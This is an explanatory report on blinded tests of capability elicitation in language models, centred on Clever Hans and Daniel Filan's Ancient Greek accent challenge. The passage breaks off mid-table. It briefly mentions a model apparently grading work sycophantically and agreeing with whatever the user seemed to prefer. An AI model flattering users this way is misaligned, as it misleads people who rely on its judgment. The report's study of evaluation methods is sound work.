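# Fair Blinded Tests of Capability Elicitation in Language Models

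## What is capability elicitation, and why test it blind?

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show what it can do. This report mostly concerns large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and then continue whatever text they receive. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. A short, plain prompt usually produces a default output, which is a single answer written without tools or revision. The same model often does better with a more careful prompt, a calculator or a few more tries, so any measurement of its ability also depends on the skill of whoever is prompting it.

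A blinded elicitation test measures more narrowly whether people who do not know the right answer can get it from the model. Blinding means withholding specified information from specified people, as when patients in a drug trial are not told whether they are taking the drug. This matters in practice because people who need a model's answer usually cannot check it. It also matters because, when a model fails at something, its defenders often reply that it could have succeeded with better prompting, and they may then show this by prompting it themselves when they already know the right answer.

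### What elicitation can add

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists five kinds of elicitation technique in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers can write prompts that push the model to think strategically or break a task into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet. They can generate many candidate answers and choose the best. Software around the model, known as a scaffold, can lead it through rounds of planning and revision. Several copies of the model can also criticise one another's work or debate it.

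The Institute estimates that the combined effect of such methods is comparable to multiplying the computation spent on training by between five and twenty. It names no study for the figure, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude. Even at the lower end, a test using only plain prompts could mistake a model for a much weaker one. For a body that looks for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is the more serious error. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers routinely risk this error because developers tend to give them limited access and days rather than weeks.

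The Institute wrote a checklist protocol to make the work less haphazard. Under the protocol, researchers should fix a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot. They should also guard against data leakage, report failures as well as successes, and try the available prompting methods exhaustively before concluding that a model cannot do something. The Institute still describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and its outline of the protocol includes no rule about what the prompt writer may know.

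A recent case shows how much a scaffold can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the benchmark on 3 September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the tests was the software around the model, which the benchmark's makers call a harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

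The two headline figures also come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The gap remains when the settings match, at 62.7% against 98.6% on the maximum setting and 54.8% against 99.9% on "high". With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had described the mechanism some weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed what it saw as two faults, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own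 runs with Astra point the same way. ARC Prize had chosen the plainer design because it wanted to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface.

The press promptly compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had also published this comparison. A score measures a model together with its scaffold, so a comparison that changes both cannot show which one caused the difference.

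The ARC-AGI-3 case is still fairly easy to interpret, because the settings govern memory and contain no solutions to the games, and nobody who knows the solutions helps the model while it plays. Elicitation by a person is harder to interpret. For example, the third technique on the Institute's list is to generate many answers and choose the best. If a person who already knows the answer does the choosing, their knowledge can improve the result.

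Suppose a model translates a page of Finnish and gets one case ending wrong. A fluent reader asks it to look again at the noun in the third sentence, and it corrects the ending. The final translation is right, but it was the reader who found the mistake. The result would be just as doubtful if the person typing knew no Finnish but the organiser of the test had remarked that the third sentence looked odd. An output can be correct because of the model's ability, the prompter's knowledge, or hints from whoever set the task, and the output alone does not show which.

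### Clever Hans

Psychologists met this problem more than a century ago in a horse named Hans. Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin began teaching Hans in 1900 as a school would teach a child, with a blackboard and spoken explanations. He showed Hans in public from 1904, and the horse, soon famous as Clever Hans, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and spelled words by a code of taps (Vezzani, 2013, *The Elberfeld Horses*). A scientific commission investigated, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

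Pfungst tested Hans with some questions whose answers the questioner knew and others whose answers nobody present knew. He alternated the two within a series so that fatigue or distraction could not explain the difference. In one experiment, he showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody had.

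In the arithmetic test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated the tests knowing the sum, he got 29 out of 31. Across all the series of tests, Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% of the time when the questioner didn't.

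Pfungst then looked for the signal. He fitted Hans with large blinders, and the horse answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. The signal was a movement of the head. The questioner bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst made these movements himself, and people who watched him closely without knowing what to look for never noticed them. Hans could not count, and the questioners, including von Osten, were unknowingly counting for him.

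In one test described in the book, Pfungst had a questioner who did not know the answers ask Hans on which weekday certain dates fell. Hans got 4 of 14 right, which is better than he usually did when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse's keeper was standing by and happened to know the weekdays of those dates. When Pfungst moved to more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out either, Hans stopped getting them right. The questioner had been blinded, but the answers may well have reached the horse through the keeper. In tests of language models, this problem is called contamination, which covers any route by which the answer, or information about it, gets to the model or the participant outside the rules.

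The horses that came after Hans are a worse example. Karl Krall, a jeweller in Elberfeld who never accepted Pfungst's explanation, trained several, and visitors came away convinced. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck drew cards without looking at them, put them in front of the horses while apparently alone with the animals, and got correct sums. According to Vezzani, a Danish conjuror called Faustinus later found that the horse Muhamed answered correctly only when it could perceive the groom, Albert, who stopped the tapping with a slight shake of the head and could do so from outside the stable. Krall ended the investigation before Faustinus could finish it, so the account is incomplete, but Vezzani thinks it is probably true. If so, Maeterlinck's not knowing the cards didn't rule out cueing, because the horse could see someone else.

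Modern psychology's working rule, as Beran (2012) puts it in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, is that someone who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. He recommends that one experimenter prepare the trial without seeing the response, and that another see the response without knowing what it should be. He does not accept promises to look straight ahead and give nothing away, because the people who make them cannot know whether they kept them. Beran applies the rule to human subjects as well as animals. He also cites a study in which the handlers of scent dogs wrongly believed that a scent was hidden at certain spots, and reported more alerts there. This suggests that a questioner with a false belief can steer a subject towards the wrong answer.

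### Steering a model without meaning to

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, introduced the comparison with the horse to the debate about language models. He made the argument in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM and repeated it in a paper the following year. He was criticizing a popular way of showing that models can reason, in which the model proposes a solution, a person replies with a suggestion, and the model keeps revising with the person's help until the solution is right. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) objects that the model may only be guessing while a person who can tell right answers from wrong ones steers it, "even if they didn’t set out to do so deliberately", in which case the credit would belong to the person.

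He proposes asking three questions about any such demonstration. Does a person or a program write the follow-up prompts? Who certifies that the final answer is correct? And do the follow-ups add knowledge about the problem, or only urge the model to try again?

A conversation with a model leaves a transcript that a reader can search for hints, which wasn't possible with Hans. But the harmless-looking prompts in the last of Kambhampati's questions can have the same effect as the jerk of the head, because the person decides when to stop. Suppose each of a model's guesses independently has a one in ten chance of being right. The chance that twenty guesses include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone who recognises the answer can type "try again" until it appears and report a success in 88% of cases, without leaving any hint in the transcript. Someone who can't recognise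 it and picks one of the twenty at random will be right in 10% of cases.

The paper argues that steering can happen, but it does not measure how much occurs in practice, because it includes no experiment comparing prompters who know the answer with prompters who do not. Kambhampati's remedy is to replace the person with a program that can verify the solution, write the follow-up prompts and certify the result. That works for plans, where a program can check each step. He concedes that nobody can write a sound verifier for something like improving an essay. The same is true of much of what people want from a model, and for those tasks the practical alternative is to have a person write the prompts without knowing the answer. Kambhampati remarked that prompting by hand loses its point when the person neither knows the answer nor can check it. A blinded test examines whether that is true.

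His wider claims date from 2023 and 2024, when he held that language models do not plan or reason in the ordinary sense but perform "approximate retrieval", a loose reconstruction of material from their training. He had good evidence at the time. GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking problems, and its performance collapsed when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that does not affect conventional planning software.

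Models have since changed a great deal. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a paper by the designers of the planning benchmark PlanBench, put OpenAI's o1 in a separate class of "large reasoning models". A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that o1-preview scored 97.8% on the standard block-stacking problems and 52.8% on a disguised version, and that its performance fell quickly on harder problems.

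*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 newly generated tasks, many of them far larger than PlanBench's. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner and none for GPT-3.5. Gemini still solved 231 when all names were replaced by random strings. In four of the eight kinds of puzzle, it often recognised the original despite the changed names, so prior exposure may have helped there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with the names changed. The conventional planners remain much cheaper to run.

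Kambhampati now accepts that reasoning models can work. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he hypothesizes that they do so by approximate retrieval, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that they reason as a human would. The two disagree about the mechanism, but the claim that language models cannot solve planning problems no longer holds.

His warning about steering does not depend on it. The planning study meets his conditions. Every model received the same kind of prompt, with two worked examples from other puzzles and a checklist of common pitfalls, and a validation program judged each plan, so no one who knew the solution could nudge the model toward it. Even with a better model, such precautions are still needed when a person does the prompting, because someone who knows the answer can still help the model fix its last mistake.

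### Who must not know what

Blinded elicitation tests divide the work much as Beran advises. The evaluator sets the task, knows the answer and writes the rules. The participant tries to get the right answer out of the model. The marker, who may be a person or a program and is sometimes the evaluator, judges whether an output is correct. Because the evaluator knows the answer, the rules have to restrict what he or she passes on, often to just "right" or "wrong". A test may apply only some of the blinds below. The Ancient Greek challenge that the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan set in April 2026 is the fullest example for the participant's side.

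| Role | What to keep from it | What a leak would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | The correct answer, and which parts of the model's output are wrong | Steering the model towards the answer, or stopping at the right guess |
| Model | The correct answer, whether in the prompt, in files and web pages within its reach or, as far as anyone can check, in its training data | Copying or recall in place of a solution |
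| Marker | Who or what produced the output, and by which method | Leniency or severity in doubtful cases, according to what the marker expects |

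## What does a complete blinded challenge look like?

Daniel Filan's challenge grew out of his Ancient Greek homework. In April 2026 he had been learning the language for a week with help from Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. At first he did the exercises in his textbook and had the model grade them. Then he began to worry that it was being sycophantic, meaning that it approved of his work whatever its quality, so he had it write out the answers itself.

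In one exercise, at the end of the third chapter, the student has to fill each gap in a passage with a word from a list, matching both the sense and the grammar. The passage consists of very simple statements about letters and words, starting with one that means "Α is a ___". Opus 4.6 made mistakes that Filan could recognise after a week's study. It corrected them when he gave it fairly specific hints, but he could give those hints only because he knew what the mistakes were.

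This put Filan in much the same position as the people who questioned Clever Hans. He knew the answer, wrote the follow-up prompts and decided when to stop. So he asked whether people who knew no Greek could get a correct answer out of the same model.

As AI systems become more capable, people will want them to do tasks that the systems can do but that nobody can check afterwards. Filan thought the exercise was a small, real example of this problem, since it had come up in his daily life and was not designed to trip the model. He also knew of no other task for which he could argue so strongly that a model fails by default but could succeed. The people most likely to try it could not easily cheat, either. AI researchers can usually look up the answers to a benchmark, but most of them have never studied Ancient Greek, and the answers to this exercise were not online.

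### The rules and how they changed

Filan published the exercise on 7 April 2026. He had originally shown the model a photograph of the textbook page, and he typed the text out for the challenge so that a misread image could not explain an error. The first version of the rules was short:

- Participants had to use Claude Opus 4.6.
- Nobody could take part who had studied Ancient or Modern Greek, who spoke Modern Greek natively, or who knew for some other reason which mistakes Filan meant.
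- Ineligible people were not to help anyone else.
- Participants sent Filan either a prompt or the answer they had got from the model, and he told them whether they had succeeded.
- A correct answer on the first try earned "bonus points", but there was no limit on the number of tries.

Filan was therefore both the evaluator and the marker. One reader asked how anyone could write a prompt that produced the correct answer without being told what it was. Filan replied that if he revealed the answer, people could just tell Claude to repeat it. The participants' job was to get the model to apply everything it knew about Greek.

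On 8 April, Filan added a note on the spirit of the challenge. The finished passage had to be in error-free classical Attic Greek, the standard dialect that classics departments teach. Participants were to work as if they had just come across the task for the first time and to use no Greek of their own. Filan considered it definitely cheating to tell Claude the correct answer, and "somewhat" or "sort of" cheating to tell it how often people succeeded or to give it incorrect answers. Participants could give it as many Ancient Greek textbooks as they liked.

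Somebody then asked whether they could have Claude teach them enough Greek to check its work. Filan allowed this, provided that they did not learn from anything else, such as a textbook written by a person. A participant could therefore paste a whole textbook into the prompt but could not read it themselves. This follows from the aim of the test, because Greek learned from Claude is knowledge elicited from the model, whereas a participant who learned Greek from a book could correct Claude's work themselves.

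Filan also published a link to one failed attempt. He asked readers not to use his verdicts to work towards the answer, for example by showing Claude the failed attempt and saying it was wrong.

He made two changes on 18 April. Someone had pointed out that at least one word in the exercise was not Attic, so he relaxed the requirement to "standard Ancient Greek". For ten days, the rules had included a requirement that the printed passage did not meet. There is no sign that anyone missed a correct answer because of this, but it could have led a careful participant to look for problems of dialect.

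For the second change, Filan added a prize, because nobody had succeeded and he wanted more people to try. The first eligible person to succeed would receive $100 and an introductory Ancient Greek textbook, chosen from those reviewed in a particular video. The offer was to run until 1 June.

The challenge lasted a day. On 19 April, Filan announced that somebody had succeeded and closed the prize to further attempts. He had received two correct submissions. He still had to check whether the earlier one was eligible, but he considered the later one definitely eligible. He later withdrew his conclusion that somebody had succeeded, because the successes had not come from Opus 4.6.

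### The hidden difficulty

Opus 4.6's mistakes were in the accents. Ancient Greek has three, written as marks over the vowels: the acute (ί), the grave (ὶ) and the circumflex (ῖ). The accent a word has in a word list can change in a sentence, depending on the neighbouring words. Someone who copies the word unchanged into a gap may therefore choose the right word but write it with the wrong accent. By default, Opus 4.6 adjusted some of the accents and not others.

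Two rules matter for the exercise. The first is that an acute accent on a word's last vowel becomes a grave when another word follows. The adjective meaning "Greek" is Ἑλληνικός and the noun meaning "word" is λόγος, so "Greek word" is Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος. The only change is that the stroke over the adjective's last vowel slopes the other way.

The second rule concerns the verbs ἐστιν ("is") and εἰσιν ("are"). Grammarians call them enclitics, meaning that they lean on the word before them and often have no accent of their own. One of three things happens, depending on the preceding word:

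| The word before the verb | What changes | Filan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Has a circumflex on its last vowel | Nothing | Ἡρακλῆς ἐστιν, "it is Hercules" |
| Can take an acute on its last vowel | That vowel has an acute | νῆσός ἐστιν, "it is an island" |
| Cannot take an acute on its last vowel | The verb gets an acute on its last vowel | λόγος ἐστίν, "it is a word" |

A word can take the acute if it already has one on its last vowel, or if its second-to-last vowel does not have one. On its own, νῆσος ("island") has a circumflex on its second-to-last vowel, so it can take an acute as well and ends up with two accents. In λόγος the second-to-last vowel already has an acute, so the accent goes on the verb instead. If another word follows the verb, the first rule applies again and turns the verb's new acute into a grave.

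The same word can therefore need different accents in neighbouring sentences. Ἑλληνικός takes a grave before λόγος but keeps its acute before the Greek word for "is". To fill a gap correctly, the model has to choose a word, put it in the right form and then accent it according to what comes next.

The exercise even contains a clue, because some of the gaps come directly before a verb that the textbook prints without an accent. Under the second rule, this is possible only if the missing word has an acute or a circumflex on its last vowel. A reader who knew the rule could immediately reject an answer without one, but a participant who knew no Greek would have no reason to look at any particular mark on a page full of them.

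One person objected that a fill-in-the-blanks exercise should not require such changes, but Filan kept the requirement and marked the submissions accordingly.

### What the participants tried

Filan received slightly more than 20 submissions through comments on his post, replies on social media and private messages. None of the answers from Opus 4.6 was correct. Some people used Opus 4.7, so the number of failures with Opus 4.6 must be somewhat smaller than the total, but Filan did not publish a breakdown by model.

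As far as he could tell, most participants used one of two strategies. Some told Claude to double-check its work for mistakes, which failed because Opus 4.6 hardly ever named accents as something to check. Others generated many attempts and asked Claude to choose the best, which failed because the model never produced the correct accent for some words.

Repeated sampling works only when the model sometimes produces the right answer. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being right, twenty attempts will include a correct answer about 2% of the time. If the chance is zero, more attempts won't help. Even if a correct version had appeared, the participants would have relied on the model to recognise it by its accents.

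One participant described acting as Claude's "accountability buddy", urging it to write Python scripts, work step by step and verify its answers independently. The participant then pasted Filan's plain prompt into a new conversation, where the model filled one gap with a different word. When asked about the difference, the model agreed that the more laborious version was better. This was weak evidence, because a model may well agree with whatever the user seems to prefer, and the laborious version was also wrong.

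Another participant told the model that it was a lecturer preparing solutions for beginners who trusted it, and asked it to rank the four best words for each gap before choosing one. The participant also tried several other prompts and found that the answers hardly varied, except for the second gap. The participant submitted the result but suspected it was wrong because it was so close to what the plain prompt produced.

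Both of them were looking at which word went into which gap, as is natural in this kind of exercise, but the model's mistakes were elsewhere. The runs also agreed on the same mistakes, which was misleading because a person who cannot check the answer might reasonably take agreement between runs as a sign that it is correct.

Filan's impression was that these efforts did worse on average than the plain prompt with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He gave no error counts, so it is hard to know how much weight this deserves. He guessed that Opus 4.6 was answering like an English speaker learning Greek, who finds the accents difficult, rather than like a native speaker, who would get them right without thinking. He said he did not know how anyone could test this. One participant had the model translate the exercise's instructions into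 Ancient Greek and used the translation as the prompt, which might have been expected to help if Filan's guess was right. If the participant used Opus 4.6, as the rules required, that attempt failed too, though one attempt can't settle the question.

The most expensive attempt came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He used his own agent orchestrator, a scaffold that divides a job among several copies of a model, and spent about $100 on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. He told the system to be thorough, to include a review stage and to add more stages if they would make a correct answer more likely. He also told it not to read the comments under Filan's post, which contained other people's attempts. He ran it once with a high computing budget and once with a lower one, and both answers were wrong.

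Greenblatt called the exercise "a relatively absurd thing to do" and said that his orchestrator was not well designed for such a task. But after looking through the transcript, he thought the system had done fairly reasonable things. The attempt makes it harder to blame the other failures on a lack of effort, although it involved only one system, which was not built for this kind of problem.

Learning the answer did not always help either. One participant spent two hours on the challenge before Filan revealed the solution. After about 15 more minutes, the participant still did not know how to build a scaffold that would work on other problems of the same kind.

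Another participant got further. After a failed attempt, and after being told the correct answer, this person managed to get a fully correct version from Opus 4.6 without any hint that Filan could identify as cheating. The prompts stressed how many tokens the model could use, so that it would not stop early, and described the grader as "arbitrarily adversarial" and "maximally strict". (Filan disputed the description.)

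Filan gave this run partial credit, which seems right. The run suggests that general pressure to continue and be exact can sometimes get Opus 4.6 to the answer. But the participant was no longer blind and could have stopped on recognising the correct version, so the run does not show that someone who didn't know the answer would have succeeded with the same prompts.

### Two approaches that nobody tried

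Filan thought afterwards that two other strategies would probably have worked, although as far as he knew nobody had tried either of them.

The first was to have Claude fill in the gaps, translate the result into English, translate that back into Greek, and use the new Greek to correct its original answers. Filan had reason to think this might work, because Opus 4.6 placed the accents correctly when he gave it the passage in English and asked for Greek. The participant would not need to know anything about accents, only to have the idea that the model might write Greek better than it completes an exercise. Filan conceded that it would have been hard to know beforehand that this would work better than anything else. He also thought the method was rather specific to translation and would not tell people much about eliciting other abilities.

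The second, which he had expressly allowed, was to have Claude teach the participant Greek. Filan had learned enough for the exercise in about a week, so a dedicated participant could have done the same. But if the participant asked what was relevant to the exercise, the model might well leave out the accents, as it did when it checked its own work. Filan suggested asking instead what the first five chapters of a standard textbook cover, since a general syllabus would probably include the accent rules even if the model did not connect them with the task. He was not certain that this would work, and he expected it to take more time than most people would give to an internet challenge.

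Both suggestions are plausible, but they came from someone who already knew what the mistakes were. A blinded test would have to show that people can find such methods without that knowledge.

### Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic describes the model as a direct upgrade from Opus 4.6 but warns that prompts written for earlier models can produce unexpected results, because Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally.

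Filan tried the new model on the exercise. It got the answer wrong, and he concluded that his challenge was still unmet. But he had not turned on adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide for each request whether to reason before answering and for how long. Users of earlier models could set a fixed reasoning budget. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, the new model does not support fixed budgets and offers adaptive thinking instead.

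The setting is easy to miss when using the model through the API. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Adaptive thinking* says that Opus 4.7 does no such reasoning unless the request explicitly turns it on. Filan did not say how he was using the model, so he may have missed the setting in some other way.

With adaptive thinking on, Opus 4.7 solved the exercise on its first attempt. Filan could only guess why. He also saw a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved it on the first attempt, with extended thinking and a slightly reformatted word list.

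So Filan himself had underestimated a model in a challenge about capability elicitation. Because he knew the correct answer, he could see that Opus 4.7's output was wrong, but not that a setting had caused the error. If he had published that first result, it would have understated the model's capability, even though he was the only person involved who was certain to recognise success.

The original post named Opus 4.6, but some participants believed they could use Opus 4.7, and Filan came to believe it too. He later said he would not have allowed Opus 4.7 if he had realised that it could solve the exercise unaided. People submitted correct answers from Opus 4.7, and some posted them publicly. Filan declared the challenge solved.

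Filan's offer of a prize greatly increased the number of attempts, but he made it on 18 April, when Opus 4.7 was already available. Participants therefore never had the incentive of the prize while the older model was the only one they could use.

Filan then retired the challenge, at least in that form. Most participants now had easy access to a model that could give them the right answer, so they were no longer working without supervision, even if they went back to Opus 4.6. A participant could compare the two models' outputs, see that the accents differed, and prompt the older model accordingly. People had also posted correct answers online, which made the problem worse.

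Filan stopped marking new attempts and said he would delete comments on his closing post that gave the full answers. He explained the accent rules but did not name the textbook or print the solution, partly to keep the challenge from becoming completely trivial and partly to make cheating harder for students with the same homework. He said he would give $50 to the first person to solve the exercise with Opus 4.7, because he had learned something useful from the submission even though it broke the rules. He promised to raise this to the full $100 if it turned out he had publicly said that Opus 4.7 was allowed. He had not found such a statement, but he had not looked very hard.

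## Why start from an answer whose mistakes are known?

When Filan published his challenge, he already had a wrong answer from Opus 4.6 and knew which words in it were wrong. Such an answer can serve as what this report calls a known-error baseline, which is output that a model gives without special help and that contains mistakes the evaluator can identify but the participants cannot.

A baseline shows that the model fails without help. If a plain prompt already produces the right answer, a participant who submits that answer has elicited nothing. The evaluator has to try the plain prompt with the settings participants will use, because those settings affect the default output, as Filan found with Opus 4.7.

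### Counting the mistakes

Known mistakes also let the evaluator detect partial improvement. Filan told participants only whether they had succeeded, but several posted their answers under Filan's *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026), and anyone can check them word by word against the accent rules. Three of the answers have the same eleven wrong accents, in an exercise with 24 gaps by one reader's count. An answer from ChatGPT has seven wrong accents, though it puts different words in two of the gaps. An answer from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has one.

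The rules allowed neither ChatGPT nor Gemini, but the comparison is still useful. All these answers are wrong, so the evaluator needs the list of mistakes, not just a verdict, to tell them apart. ChatGPT put the grave accent on all four adjectives that the other three answers got wrong, and its seven wrong accents are all on words before "is" or "are". If a participant's prompt had brought Opus 4.6 from eleven mistakes down to those seven, the evaluator would have learned something, even though the verdict would have been the same.

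The Gemini answer also shows why an evaluator should test the marker on known mistakes. The participant who submitted it had asked Claude, ChatGPT and a second Gemini account to check it rigorously, and all three declared it correct despite one wrong accent. Anyone planning to use a model as the marker could find such a weakness beforehand by having the model mark the baseline.

That trial also needs correct answers, because a marker that rejects everything will catch every mistake. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, gave five language models step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles and asked where the first mistake was. About 85% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer. Rejecting every solution unread would have scored 78 on the paper's measure of telling right answers from wrong ones, higher than about two thirds of the combinations of model, puzzle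 and prompt. Prompts that made a model check every step separately also led it to report more mistakes in solutions that had none.

A marker can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore score separately whether a model recognises that a solution is flawed and whether it names the flaw that a human expert found. Their solutions cover subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. One of the programming tests consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict on a piece of code but misidentify what is wrong with it. An evaluator with a list of known mistakes can run the same check by asking the marker to name them.

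A marker may miss mistakes even when it has the correct answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models wrong solutions to mathematics problems along with the reference solutions, and according to its full title, the models still could not spot the errors. Those were 2025 models, but testing the marker on known mistakes takes little enough effort to do with any model.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

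A model's default answer may be wrong because the model lacks the knowledge it needs, or because it has the knowledge and fails to use it. If Opus 4.6 had never learned how Greek accents work, the failure of about 20 submissions would not reflect the participants' skill at prompting.

To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs a positive control, which is a run in which the model gets help known to be sufficient. Laboratories use the same device when they run a test on a sample that definitely contains the substance they are looking for. If the test misses it there, a negative result elsewhere means little. For a model, the evaluator compares a plain run with a helped run, and there are four possible combinations:

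| Plain run | Helped run | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The answer is within the model's reach with that help, so a blinded test is worth running, unless the help gave the answer away |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the knowledge, or the evaluator chose the wrong kind of help |
| Right | Right | There is nothing left to elicit |
| Right | Wrong | The help does harm, the plain run was lucky, or the answer key contains an error |

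One run without help and one with help are not enough, because a model's answers vary. Suppose a model gets a task right half the time, with or without help. In a quarter of such comparisons, the run without help will fail and the run with help will succeed, so useless help will seem to have worked. The evaluator should repeat both kinds of run and compare their success rates.

Help can make an answer worse. Tyen and colleagues also had a model redo solutions from the mistaken step onwards. Some of those solutions had reached the right answer despite the mistake, and on two of the five puzzles, redoing them made about 11% of the right answers wrong.

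A blinded test needs a wrong plain run paired with a right helped run, and what that pair shows depends on what the help contained. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning about images, reports a 200-example experiment in which models answered questions with different amounts of information about an earlier, mistaken attempt. Showing them the faulty reasoning hardly improved their answers. Marking the wrong step helped modestly, and naming the type of error helped most. Marking the step or naming the error gives the model knowledge about the problem, so a model that then succeeds has not shown that it could have diagnosed the mistake itself.

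### How Filan knew that the model could do it

Filan had two kinds of evidence that Opus 4.6 could produce the right accents. First, when he gave the model hints about its mistakes, it eventually corrected them, though he had to push it several times and know when to stop.

Filan did not publish the hints, and their wording matters a great deal. A reminder to check the accents reveals the type of error, as in the *MMErroR* experiment. A remark that a particular word has the wrong accent reveals much more, because there are few alternatives. Suppose each of the eleven words could plausibly take only two accentuations. Random choices would get all eleven right once in 2¹¹, or 2,048, attempts. Someone who is told which words are wrong could switch those and get the whole passage right on the next try, without knowing any Greek. Filan described his hints as only somewhat specific, so they probably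 gave away less than this, but a result obtained with them is weak evidence that the model supplied the knowledge.

The second kind is better, and in his *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026), Filan calls it his most convincing argument. He translated the passage into English and had Opus 4.6 translate it back into Ancient Greek, and the model got all the accents right. English words don't have these accents, so the prompt couldn't have shown where to put them. If Filan translated the completed passage, the English revealed the meaning of each missing word. That would matter if the model had chosen the wrong words, but Opus 4.6's mistakes were in the accents.

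However, the retranslated Greek contained a different mistake. The Greek word for "not" is οὐκ before a plain vowel and οὐχ before a vowel with an "h" sound in front of it. Opus 4.6 wrote οὐκ where it should have written οὐχ. Filan compares this to confusing "a" and "an".

The mistake does not count against the model in the exercise itself, because the textbook prints οὐχ in the passage and the model only has to copy it. But the challenge asked for Greek without any errors, and the retranslated passage also fails that standard. The back-translation is therefore a positive control only for the accents, not for producing the whole passage.

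It also makes the method harder to use blind. A participant who compared the two Greek versions would find that they differ in the accents, where the new version is right, and in the word for "not", where it is wrong. A participant who doesn't know Greek could avoid having to judge between them by trusting the printed text where it exists and using the new version only for the gaps, but would have to think of doing so.

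The missing control for the whole passage came later, when the participant, who had by then been told the answer, got a fully correct version from Opus 4.6. Knowing the answer doesn't invalidate a positive control, since the evaluator who runs one knows it too. The run shows that the model can produce the complete answer, but not how often it does so.

Opus 4.6 may have had trouble reading the accents in the exercise, regardless of what it knew about them. Filan guessed that Opus 4.7 did better partly because its new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, made the accents easier to handle. But a reader of the retrospective ran some Greek words through what they described as both models' tokenizers and found that the words were cut the same way. The only clear difference was in the underscores that mark a gap. The check was informal, and the reader knows no Greek. Filan's other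 guess, that the newer model is more capable, remains possible.

The exercise even contains one of the accents that the model missed. The word for "letters" belongs in a gap before "are" in the second sentence, and the textbook prints it, correctly accented, before the same verb in the third. The three answers with eleven mistakes have γράμματα in the gap and the correct γράμματά a few words later.

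Filan concluded that the knowledge is somehow inaccessible to Opus 4.6 when the problem comes in this form, or that the model doesn't put in the effort to use it. The evidence supports him on the accents, but it's less clear that the model knows the rules explicitly. Opus 4.6 consistently changed the accent on ἀλλά ("but") correctly when it put the word in a gap, and Filan suspected that this was because the word hardly ever appears in real text without something after it. The correct accents in the back-translation may likewise come from familiarity with continuous Greek text. If so, an evaluator can say that the model can write the passage correctly, but should be more careful about saying that it could explain or check what it wrote.

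### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Filan's hints worked because he found the mistakes and left the model to fix them. Tyen and colleagues measured these two steps separately. Their data set contains 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in 52.87% of cases.

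To test fixing, the researchers had software cut a solution off just before the mistaken step. PaLM 2 then wrote that step again, with up to eight tries at producing something different, and continued to the end. As a comparison, the software did the same from a randomly chosen step. The figures below are the percentages of originally wrong answers that became right:

| Puzzle | Restart at the true mistake | Restart at a random step |
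|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
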